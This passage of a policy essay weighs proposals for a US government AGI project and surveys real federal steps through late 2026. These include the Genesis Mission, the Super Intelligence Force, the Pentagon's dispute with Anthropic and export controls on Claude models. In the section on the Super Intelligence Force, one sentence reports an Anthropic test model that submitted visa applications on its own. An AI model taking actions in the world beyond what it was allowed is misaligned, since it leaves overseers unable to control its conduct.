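- spread AI through the economy, with public education and local offices like those that advise farmers
- build useful civilian applications in areas such as schooling and health care
- pay for research into approaches that companies neglect
- pay for research on safety and security
- collect better data, including records of how experts solve problems
- expand the energy supply, especially nuclear power
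- use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China

Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb, and think the country that uses it best will gain the most. On this view, building AGI first in a secret project would matter less than using it well. They also argue that such a project would frighten the public, as they think happened with nuclear power. They blame that industry's slow growth partly on its link with nuclear weapons, since by their count it has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. A reader who agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence will be a decisive weapon has little reason to accept any of this, and neither side can prove its forecast.

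Apollo is a good comparison for the program's openness but a poor one for its organization. NASA had one goal and a deadline, while a program with seven aims looks more like the federal energy research that followed the oil shocks. Chessen and Martell don't name an agency to lead the program or say who could stop a dangerous training run. They want protection for expensive models, which they call critical national assets, so "open" doesn't mean that anyone could download the weights.

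A newer design keeps the government even further from the models. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, written by Benson Pham, a 2026 graduate of San Diego State University, proposes a National AGI Consortium to work alongside the Genesis Mission. Companies would hold a majority on its board and match the federal money. The consortium would arrange power and shared computing and fund work that no single company has enough reason to pay for, such as safety benchmarks and research into how models work internally. It couldn't build its own AGI products.

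Pham's main precedent is Sematech, a group of 14 American chipmakers that formed in the 1980s to catch up with Japan. The companies and the Pentagon split its budget of $200 million a year, and the group wasn't allowed to sell chips. In 1994 its board voted to stop taking federal money after 1996. Pham wants similar discipline for an AGI project, with independent audits, Defense Department oversight and a vote in Congress every five years on whether to continue.

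The plan has two weaknesses. Pham wants the consortium to spread its spending across many states so that Congress will defend it, but that would also make it hard to close, even if the law requires five-year votes. And because companies would control the board, they would have a large say in the benchmarks that others use to judge their models. The consortium is also hardly an AGI project in the Commission's sense, since it would help all its members move faster but would not build AGI itself.

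### Control without ownership

Some people, including Spencer Ackerman in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), want the government to own the labs. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke think the government probably won't need to own them. Their *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024) introduced that term for a process in which the state gains control of frontier labs step by step, through contracts, security rules and oversight. They say explicitly that they aren't recommending it.

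Their list has 13 groups of policies, each ranging from mild to severe. The government might place a permanent official inside a lab, require security clearances for important researchers, or approve large training runs in advance. It might also appoint some of a lab's directors, as regulators did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. The mild end includes ordinary contracts and reporting rules, which apply to thousands of companies that are not usually considered nationalized. The term fits better when several of the stronger measures apply to one lab at once.

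Cheng and Katzke illustrate the idea with invented scenarios. In one, set in 2029, American intelligence agencies find signs that China is developing swarms of drones that could fight without human direction. The US government responds with security clearances, seats on the labs' boards, limits on sharing research and permits for advanced chips, but the labs stay in private hands. In their most extreme case, set in 2035, a biotech startup finds an AI method that makes it easy to design deadly viruses. The government buys the startup and bans similar research, but does not take over the large AI labs.

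They give several reasons why full nationalization is unlikely. American politicians tend to believe that competition produces innovation. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work was closely tied to the rest of their businesses. That argument is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI, though either would still be very expensive to buy. Smaller steps are also legally easier. As Redwood Research points out in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the president can change export controls or use emergency economic powers without a vote in Congress, while nationalization would need one.

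A reader named Akash replied that a government truly alarmed about superintelligence would find a way around these legal and economic obstacles, and that the result would be full nationalization or something very close to it. The Cairo Review similarly expects the outcome to depend on how governments see the risk and on sudden advances in AI. The authors answered Akash that owning a lab is different from controlling it, and that Washington mostly wants control over uses such as cyberwarfare and weapons development. They also expected politicians to take three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, and to try many smaller measures in the meantime. Full nationalization would then depend partly on whether those measures worked.

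Cheng and Katzke present their forecast as a rival to Aschenbrenner's, which they describe as nationalization. The two forecasts are closer than that suggests, because Aschenbrenner's joint venture could also leave the labs in private hands. They differ mainly on whether the labs will merge. So far the labs remain separate, and the government has taken smaller steps, such as the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which looked like an attempt to control one company's terms of service. But Aschenbrenner's forecast allows for the project to start as late as 2028, so it's too early to call him wrong.

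*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) forecasts a classified track for AI development, for the same reasons that the government once needed classified computer networks. It also expects the government to control strategic uses of AI without owning the underlying science. The paper compares this with nuclear technology but acknowledges that model weights can spread around the world within hours. That would make government control much harder to keep.

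### The designs compared

"Not stated" means that the design leaves the question open.

| Design | Position | Who owns the models | Who commands | Where | How secret | How many projects | Allies | Once AGI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission | Recommends | Not stated | Executive branch | Not stated | Not stated | One program, several contractors | Not stated | Not stated |
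| Situational Awareness | Predicts and favors | Joint venture, terms open | Senate-confirmed officials | Secure US site | Very, but Congress knows | One | UK, Japan, South Korea, NATO | State keeps military uses, firms sell the rest |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | Recommends | Not stated | A general, for the Washington cluster | Military base, for that cluster | Strict security | Several | Cooperate on security | Agencies adopt it |
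| Harris and Harris | Urge preparation | Partnership, investors share profits | Energy Department supervises, labs run it | New remote data center | Known to exist, work secret | One | Share benefits | Sell what is safe to sell |
| Chessen and Martell | Recommend, if there is a project | Not stated | Civilians | Nationwide | Public, models protected | Many | Not stated | Spread it through the economy |
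| *Soft Nationalization* | Predicts only | Mostly companies | Companies, under growing state control | Existing labs | Rises with the threat | Several | Not stated | State controls security uses |
| Hamiltonian Journal | Recommends | Companies | Board with a company majority | Companies and national labs | Not stated | Several competitors | Not stated | Not stated |

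## Would a government project reach AGI sooner, and would being first matter?

The designs differ a great deal, but most of their supporters start from the same argument, that a government project would reach AGI sooner and that being first would matter. The claim about speed is weaker than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests, because private companies already spend far more on AI than the wartime government spent on the bomb. Whether being first would matter depends mostly on how quickly AI can improve AI, which is still unsettled.

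### The case in five premises

1. AGI is near enough that a large effort now could reach it within a few years.
2. The first country to control AGI will gain a decisive advantage over the others, or at least a lasting one.
3. A rival that got there first, which usually means China, would misuse that advantage.
4. Private American labs, left to themselves, may lose to that rival or have their work stolen.
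5. The government can speed up the work or make it more secure.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs a similar argument before criticizing it. The reconstruction has no premise about private labs or the government's abilities, because the paper is about whether a country should race at all, and companies could do the racing. The case for a government project needs premises about both, and these deserve at least as much testing as the premises about superintelligence.

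Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why racing looks attractive. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing scores higher whatever the other country does, so both race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. The points only rank the outcomes, and the ranking can change. If a race between two countries were likely enough to end in catastrophe, each might prefer losing to racing, and racing would no longer be the best response to a rival who races.

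The argument also depends on all five premises being true. Someone who gave each premise an independent 70 percent chance would give all five together only about a 17 percent chance. A 17 percent chance might still justify a project, since losing to a hostile superintelligence would be terrible, but the benefit would have to outweigh the dangers the project created in the other 83 percent of cases.

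### When money buys speed

Expert opinion has moved toward the view that AGI is near. In 2020, according to Levin and Maas, a large share of AI researchers expected AI to outperform people at many or all tasks within four or five decades. By 2025, many researchers expected AGI within ten years, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026. People who raise money to build AGI have reasons to say it is close, but many others have also moved toward that view.

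A crash program might not speed up AGI, even if AGI is near. Levin and Maas argue that money speeds up a technology only once researchers know what steps would lead to it. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942, physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that thousands of people could work on at the same time.

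Levin and Maas use "surface area" to mean how much of a problem many people can work on at once. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few people having the right ideas in the right order, and hiring more people doesn't help much. A government can speed up progress by spending more money when the surface area is large. They use "runway" for the period when a huge engineering effort could reach AGI within several years.

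There may never be a period when AGI is clearly achievable with enough funding. A single insight that costs little to find might suddenly make it possible on existing machines, in which case a giant budget would have made little difference. A government can also misjudge how close it is to AGI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something close to AGI when researchers had only a primitive idea of what it would take.

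Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a field has reached the runway. Here is how they look in late 2026.

| Sign | What it would mean | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped sub-problems | Solving a known list of problems would produce AGI | Partly: researchers can name gaps but can't show that the list is complete |
| A known production function | Researchers can predict what more chips, data or time will achieve | Partly: more computing power improves models fairly predictably, but nobody knows how much AGI needs |
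| Dependence on capital | Progress relies on equipment more than on rare discoveries | Largely |
| Parallel approaches | Failure of one method doesn't stop the field | Largely: several labs pursue their own methods |
| Fast feedback | Researchers quickly learn whether an idea works | Fast for code and mathematics, slow for open-ended work |
| Behavior of insiders | Labs seek and attract far more money, or governments become more nationalistic | Yes |

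Insiders' behavior has changed the most. In 2020, Levin and Maas doubted that the field had reached the "runway," the point at which the path to AGI is clear enough for a large project to speed up progress. One reason was that no AI lab had secured even several billion dollars a year. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, spread over several years, was then a large sum. Judged by funding, insiders now act as if the path is clear, but they could be making the same mistake as DARPA while spending far more.

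Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and how it performs on long, messy ones. When they tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is sensible because results like this go out of date quickly.

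On balance, money can probably now buy a good deal of progress toward AGI. But this is a problem for supporters of a government project, because private investors recognized it and began funding rapid development before any government did.

### What the state could add

Berg and Ho give the most useful estimate of how much a project would speed up AI development. They suppose that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of GDP that NASA received at the height of Apollo, and uses the chips it buys for a single 100-day training run. By the end of 2027, such a run could use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 did, roughly two years earlier than on the existing trend. Merging the chips that separate companies control would account for about one of those two years, because it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power.

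When Berg and Ho published this in July 2025, they expected Nvidia's American customers to spend close to $244 billion a year anyway. Private spending has since gone far beyond that. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. That total is spread over many years, with leases of up to 30 years, and includes some items unrelated to AI, but it is still 75 to 100 times what the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money. A government that added $244 billion a year would be competing with these companies for the same chips, and might mostly drive up the price.

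So if a project brought AGI closer, it would probably do so through pooled computing power, or through things that companies can't easily buy.

- **Power.** The run that Berg and Ho describe would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Large power plants normally take about five years to build. The government could send electricity from existing plants to the project and put its orders for new equipment first, so this may be where it could help most.
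- **Land and permits.** Federal land and faster permits could save months.
- **Priority.** A DX rating would put the project's orders for equipment first.
- **Classified data.** The government has weapons test results, satellite images and intelligence reports that no company can train on. They would be useful for military systems but probably wouldn't do much for general ability, which models get mainly from public text, code and practice problems.
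- **Money that doesn't depend on the stock market.** The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that private finance is what separates AI from the Manhattan Project. He repeats a colleague's remark that canceling the bomb would not have crashed the market. If investors lost their nerve, a government could keep building.

The last of these is a better argument for public money than it may seem, because the current boom depends on investors who could change their minds within a week. But it is a stronger argument for having a plan for a crash than for starting a project during a boom. The government could also provide power, land and permits while leaving the labs separate, since only pooling computing power requires a merger.

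### What a merger might cost

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much time pooling the American labs' chips would save. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a scenario in which a lab going at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that research has diminishing returns, so that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace. On that assumption, pooling would cut the 18 months to about 11.

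Seven months could matter a great deal in a close race, but merging the labs could easily cause that much delay. The labs have different software, and Google trains its models on chips of its own design, which made up about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Moving a large model from one type of chip to another takes skilled people away from improving it. In Gan's scenario, a lab uses half of its computing power to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety, and the remaining 45 percent to serve customers. Using the customers' share for research too would speed up the work but cut off the revenue that pays for the next data center.

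Merging the labs' staff might be harder than pooling their chips. A top-secret clearance often takes many months, and many of the labs' best researchers are foreign citizens, who normally can't get one. The government could make exceptions, as it did for some of the European refugees who worked on the atomic bomb, but it couldn't easily stop staff who disliked the new rules or the new boss from quitting.

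Some delays are unrelated to how a project is organized. Before a lab attempts a much larger training run, it tests its methods on smaller ones, and each has to finish before the next can start. Berg and Ho think this may be one reason GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than OpenAI expected.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, concludes that merging the Western AGI projects into one probably wouldn't do much to raise the chance that the United States reaches AGI before China. It weighs the gain in computing power against more bureaucracy, less innovation and a likely Chinese reaction. Forethought isn't confident in this conclusion, and says that a surprisingly efficient merger or a severe chip shortage in China would change it.

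### Would private labs lose to China?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and that American AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Yet the performance gap between the two countries' models didn't last, partly because AI became much cheaper to run. The price of processing a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

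Ten times the computing power didn't produce a lasting lead, so it's hard to see why merging the labs would. Supporters of a project could still cite the lack of a lasting lead as proof that private labs are in danger of losing.

A country can also be good at catching up without being close to overtaking. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if American labs slow down have misjudged China's capabilities. If he is right, the labs don't need a government project to stay ahead of China, although they may still need protection from spies. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. This is a strong argument for better security, which the government could require without taking over the research.

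The premise that a rival would misuse AGI is probably the easiest to accept. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual fear that an authoritarian state would dominate the world permanently, abolish free elections and control its population completely. Even a reader with a kinder view of the Chinese government might not want any foreign state to have that much power. But this fear depends on the assumptions that AGI would give its owner the power to dominate everyone else and that the owner could control the AGI.

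### How a lead could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A better economy or a stronger air force falls far short of that. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term popular.

The argument that reaching AGI first would give a country a military advantage depends on AI that does AI research. A lab with a model as good as its best researchers could run a very large number of copies, day and night. The copies would build a better model, which would do the research faster still, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. The lab's country could then turn its technical lead into a military one by putting its AI to work on weapons, factories and cyberattacks.

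The loop is why a few months might matter so much. In Gan's scenario, research at the end of the 18 months goes ten times as fast as at the start, with the same computing power. The leading lab takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. When it finishes, a rival still six months behind has covered less than a third of the distance, so the same gap in time has become a huge gap in ability. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the problem and did not estimate them from data, but any model in which AI research speeds up sharply will give a similar result. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise said that a lead of mere months could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and something substantially superhuman.

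To be decisive, the lead would also have to overcome nuclear weapons, since a country that can still destroy American cities can refuse American demands. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence would make this possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes two ways it might happen. AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or it could design a missile defense that stops every missile. Other analysts doubt it. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so they would be hard to hack even with advanced AI. And a superintelligence might design a perfect missile defense in a week, but the United States would still have to build the interceptors, probably in view of Chinese satellites.

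Reaching AGI first would therefore be only one of the things a project had to get right. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the others for a US national project: staying ahead, keeping dangerous abilities away from terrorists, avoiding a war, keeping control of the AI, preventing a seizure of power at home, and turning better AI into a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI, and they consider such a project unacceptably dangerous. Readers more optimistic about AI could reject that verdict and still find the list useful, because most proposals focus much more on winning the race than on what comes afterward.

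### Why a lead might not last

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI is a bad subject for a race because knowledge about it leaks so easily. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1. Companies can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

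Gan puts this kind of leakage into an equation:

*follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's ability − follower's ability)*

The symbol δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and Gan sets it at about 11 percent. A wider gap gives the follower more to copy. In his scenario, a country six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as the gap closed.

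In the model, a leader that speeds up through a crash program therefore pulls ahead, but some of its gains go to the country it is trying to beat. If the project could keep its discoveries secret, it would lower δ and hold its lead for longer, which may be the best reason to have one.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. Copying these takes factories, enormous investment and practical skills that nobody has fully written down. AI research spreads more easily, through papers and through people who change jobs.

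They also doubt that an intelligence explosion would keep the leader in front. Most technologies give diminishing returns, and faster research would eventually run short of chips and electricity. A rival would catch up once its own AI began improving itself. This is a reasonable long-run forecast, but it doesn't fully answer Aschenbrenner, whose argument only requires an enormous lead that lasts long enough to act on.

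A country that reached AGI first would still have to decide to act on its lead. Arbel and Tokson say that it could win the race permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use or threaten to use the bomb to stop the Soviet Union from building one. An American president with a temporary lead in superintelligence might behave the same way, and then being first would give the United States a few years of advantage at most. A president who intended to behave differently would need to explain to voters and allies that "winning the race" meant attacking or subjugating a country that had not attacked first.

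### Getting AGI first, or using it well

Like Chessen and Martell, Kapoor and two colleagues think that using AI well matters more than building it first. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organizations can adjust. In their example, even if AI could design new drugs very quickly, patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials. A country that found a safe way to run faster trials might gain more than the country with the best model. Two of the three had already set out this general view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

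History gives this view some support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studied how earlier technological revolutions changed the balance between great powers. Ding found that the country that pioneered a technology didn't necessarily gain the most from it. The gains depended on the ability to spread the technology through the whole economy, which usually took decades. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and calls for AI to reach classrooms, factories and start-ups as well as battlefields, which a secret project would do little to achieve.

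Those who expect rapid change reply that AGI, unlike electricity, could help install itself. It could rewrite a company's software, train its staff and fill in the forms for the regulator, so past technologies would be a poor guide to how fast it spreads. This could well be true of office work, but it is less convincing for anything that needs new buildings, new laws or the public's trust.

I think the two sides are partly talking about different kinds of advantage. Economic strength comes from millions of businesses using a technology well, so slow adoption would hold back the winner of a race. A military advantage may need far fewer people, since one agency with a few hundred staff could use a superhuman hacking system without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt AI. If that system could disable a rival's defenses, Ding's history would be a poor guide. If it couldn't, the country that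 used AI best would probably have the advantage, regardless of who built it first.

### The bomb as a model for the goal

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that analysts have paid too little attention to the Manhattan Project framing in particular. She finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, because in both fields a single person has too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people.

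But while a nuclear weapon kills when a government uses it, an AI model may do its damage months after its release, when strangers use it to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful, general tool that its users can improve. Officials running a government program would therefore have to build the system and also decide who could use it and for what, and keep deciding as it improved. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with these threats, and a crash program would tend to leave it less.

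An AGI project would also lack the clear end point that the Manhattan Project had in a working bomb. A team that believed it had built AGI would have a strong reason to start on a better version immediately, especially if it thought China was doing the same.

One similarity between the bomb and AI might help a government. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a nuclear explosion and a large language model both depend on limited physical inputs. The bomb needed uranium and plutonium, while AI's inputs include advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Factories and power plants are much harder to copy than ideas, and governments have long experience of paying for them. Arbel and Tokson therefore think a lasting American lead would come from chip design, chipmaking machines, data centers and power generation. A government could support all of these without trying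 to build AGI itself.

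## Which parts of such a project has the US government put in place?

As of December 2026, the US government has no public program to build AGI. It has a program for doing science with AI, the Genesis Mission, and a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It has also started telling private labs when they can release a model and to whom. The Commission did not ask for this, and the Trump administration came into office promising to leave the industry alone.

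### One goal

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Its purpose is to speed up scientific research, so it is not the program the Commission wanted, although the order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI*, mentions neither AGI nor the Manhattan Project.

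The secretary of energy runs the mission through the department's national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and decades of scientific data. The president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. The main thing they have to build is a "closed-loop" platform for experiments, which would work roughly like this:

1. Researchers use the laboratories' data to train a scientific foundation model, a large AI model meant for research.
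2. The model proposes experiments. It might suggest 200 alloys that could survive inside a fusion reactor.
3. A robotic laboratory makes and tests the alloys.
4. The results go back to the model, which suggests a better batch.

The White House hopes that research that once took years will take weeks or months, but its overall target of making federal research far more productive "within a decade" is much less urgent. The Manhattan Project, by comparison, produced a working bomb less than three years after Groves was appointed.

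The mission also lacks a single goal. Its priority fields include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, space exploration, quantum computing and semiconductors, and success in one wouldn't complete the work in the others.

Some of this work could still bring AGI closer as a side effect. Better chips would help every AI lab, and software that can plan and run chemistry experiments might help with experiments on AI. But a model that predicts how plasma behaves in a reactor may be useless for unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract. A later president could also use the laboratories' computers for something else.

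The government's other stated goal sounds closer to the Commission's, but it covers all AI. When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, he said its task was to make sure that America continues to lead the world in "Super Intelligence", which is now the government's term for AI. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) reports that the renaming order temporarily gives the term the legal definition that "artificial intelligence" already had. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. Until Congress adopts one, a promise to lead in superintelligence is legally a promise to lead in AI, which has no defined endpoint.

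### Money

In July 2026 the administration announced 278 Genesis projects and more than $5 billion, a large sum for a science program. Split evenly, $5 billion would give each project about $18 million. That would pay for a team of researchers and some equipment, but OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train.

The sum is about 4 percent of what the government would spend in a year if it matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy. It is also about what private companies spend on AI in two days.

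The Commission also wanted long contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The government does buy from them. In the summer of 2025, for example, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These contracts cover products and services for defense work, and none of them pays a lab to build AGI. In December 2025, 24 organizations, including several frontier labs, agreed to work with the Energy Department on Genesis. Those agreements leave the labs in charge of their most advanced work. They also give the mission access to good models and chips without the government having to fund a competitor to the labs, which is probably a sensible way to do science.

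### Priority over other buyers

There is no public sign that the secretary of defense has given AI a DX rating, the step the Commission described in most detail. The administration has mostly helped with land and permits instead. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for large data centers, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for possible AI data centers, including the old Manhattan Project site at Oak Ridge. But a company that builds on one of these sites can serve its own customers, and the government hasn't promised to put the company's orders for chips or transformers ahead of anyone else's.

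A real priority system would also require officials to choose which lab came first, or to merge the labs, but in June 2026 the White House said that Trump and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers". In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. A government running a crash program to beat China would find those sales hard to explain, whatever their merits.

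### Central command

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, in a post on his social network, Truth Social. It has four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

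The Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The group is at least comparable in seniority to the committee that supervised Groves during the Manhattan Project.

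The Super Intelligence Force appears to have less power than the Manhattan Project did. Groves could order a contractor to start building a factory, but nothing public suggests that Clayton has the authority to make OpenAI start a training run. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that Trump hadn't said what the Force could do. His announcement gave no budget and described a body that would coordinate the federal effort and talk to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure companies and AI firms.

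The leaders do have powers through their regular jobs. Ferguson's agency can demand documents from companies and take them to court, and Michael has influence over what the Pentagon buys. But the four leaders don't include the energy secretary, who runs Genesis, or the commerce secretary, whose department enforces export controls. A central command for an AGI project would need both secretaries.

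The Force's first formal meeting, on October 15, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period will end in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the members adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

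Michael's assignment comes closer to real authority. He is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about security breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders told the labs that late reporting and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they didn't say what would happen to a company that reported late.

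The Force also oversees an accord that six companies signed with Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

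In December the Force got the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to agree to deadlines. Microsoft and Amazon aren't included. By the end of 2026, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and publish a timeline for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

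This work is useful, but it resembles a regulator's, though the Force can't issue regulations. The Force doesn't pool the companies' chips, assign research tasks or set a date for AGI.

Authority over AI seems to be moving toward the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is meant to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting gives the White House far less control than wartime command would, but it makes it easier for the president's staff to influence work that technical experts would otherwise do on their own.

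### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has gone furthest in trying to control private models. The first big test came in early 2026, in a fairly narrow contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to drop them.

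He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as so important that the government had to have it. He also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would treat the company as too dangerous for the military to buy from. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other.

The first threat was legally doubtful. The Pentagon didn't need priority over other buyers, because it already had Claude and only wanted it on different terms. A supplier can refuse a rated order from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and weapons were among those terms. If the Pentagon had also wanted Claude retrained, it would have been ordering a product that didn't exist. The Act has other provisions, and a court might have interpreted them broadly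 in a national emergency, but the government never tested this.

After Anthropic refused to give way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon carried out its other threat by designating the company a supply chain risk. Congress wrote the laws behind such designations mainly to keep out suppliers that a hostile country might use for spying or sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

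The episode seems to me awkward for supporters of a national project, though some people cite it as proof that Washington is nationalizing the labs. When a leading lab refused the military's terms, the government's strongest practical response was to stop buying from it. That hurts the company and may persuade others to be more accommodating, but it also turns away some of the researchers a national project would need most.

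### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

The government found a more effective tool on June 2, when Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. The aim is to let trusted organizations find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get hold of the same model. Officials were to develop a classified test of how good a model is at hacking to decide which models the order covers.

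The arrangement was supposed to be voluntary. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the order doesn't authorize any mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement, because the order didn't rely on any law that would allow it, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

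Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used an existing law to apply export controls to Anthropic, which then withdrew its two most powerful models. Export controls cover physical goods such as chips, but also technology that a foreigner can use over the internet and, in some cases, technology shown to a foreign citizen inside the United States. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, probably because an AI company can't easily check the citizenship of every customer. Anthropic was able to restore the models on July 1.

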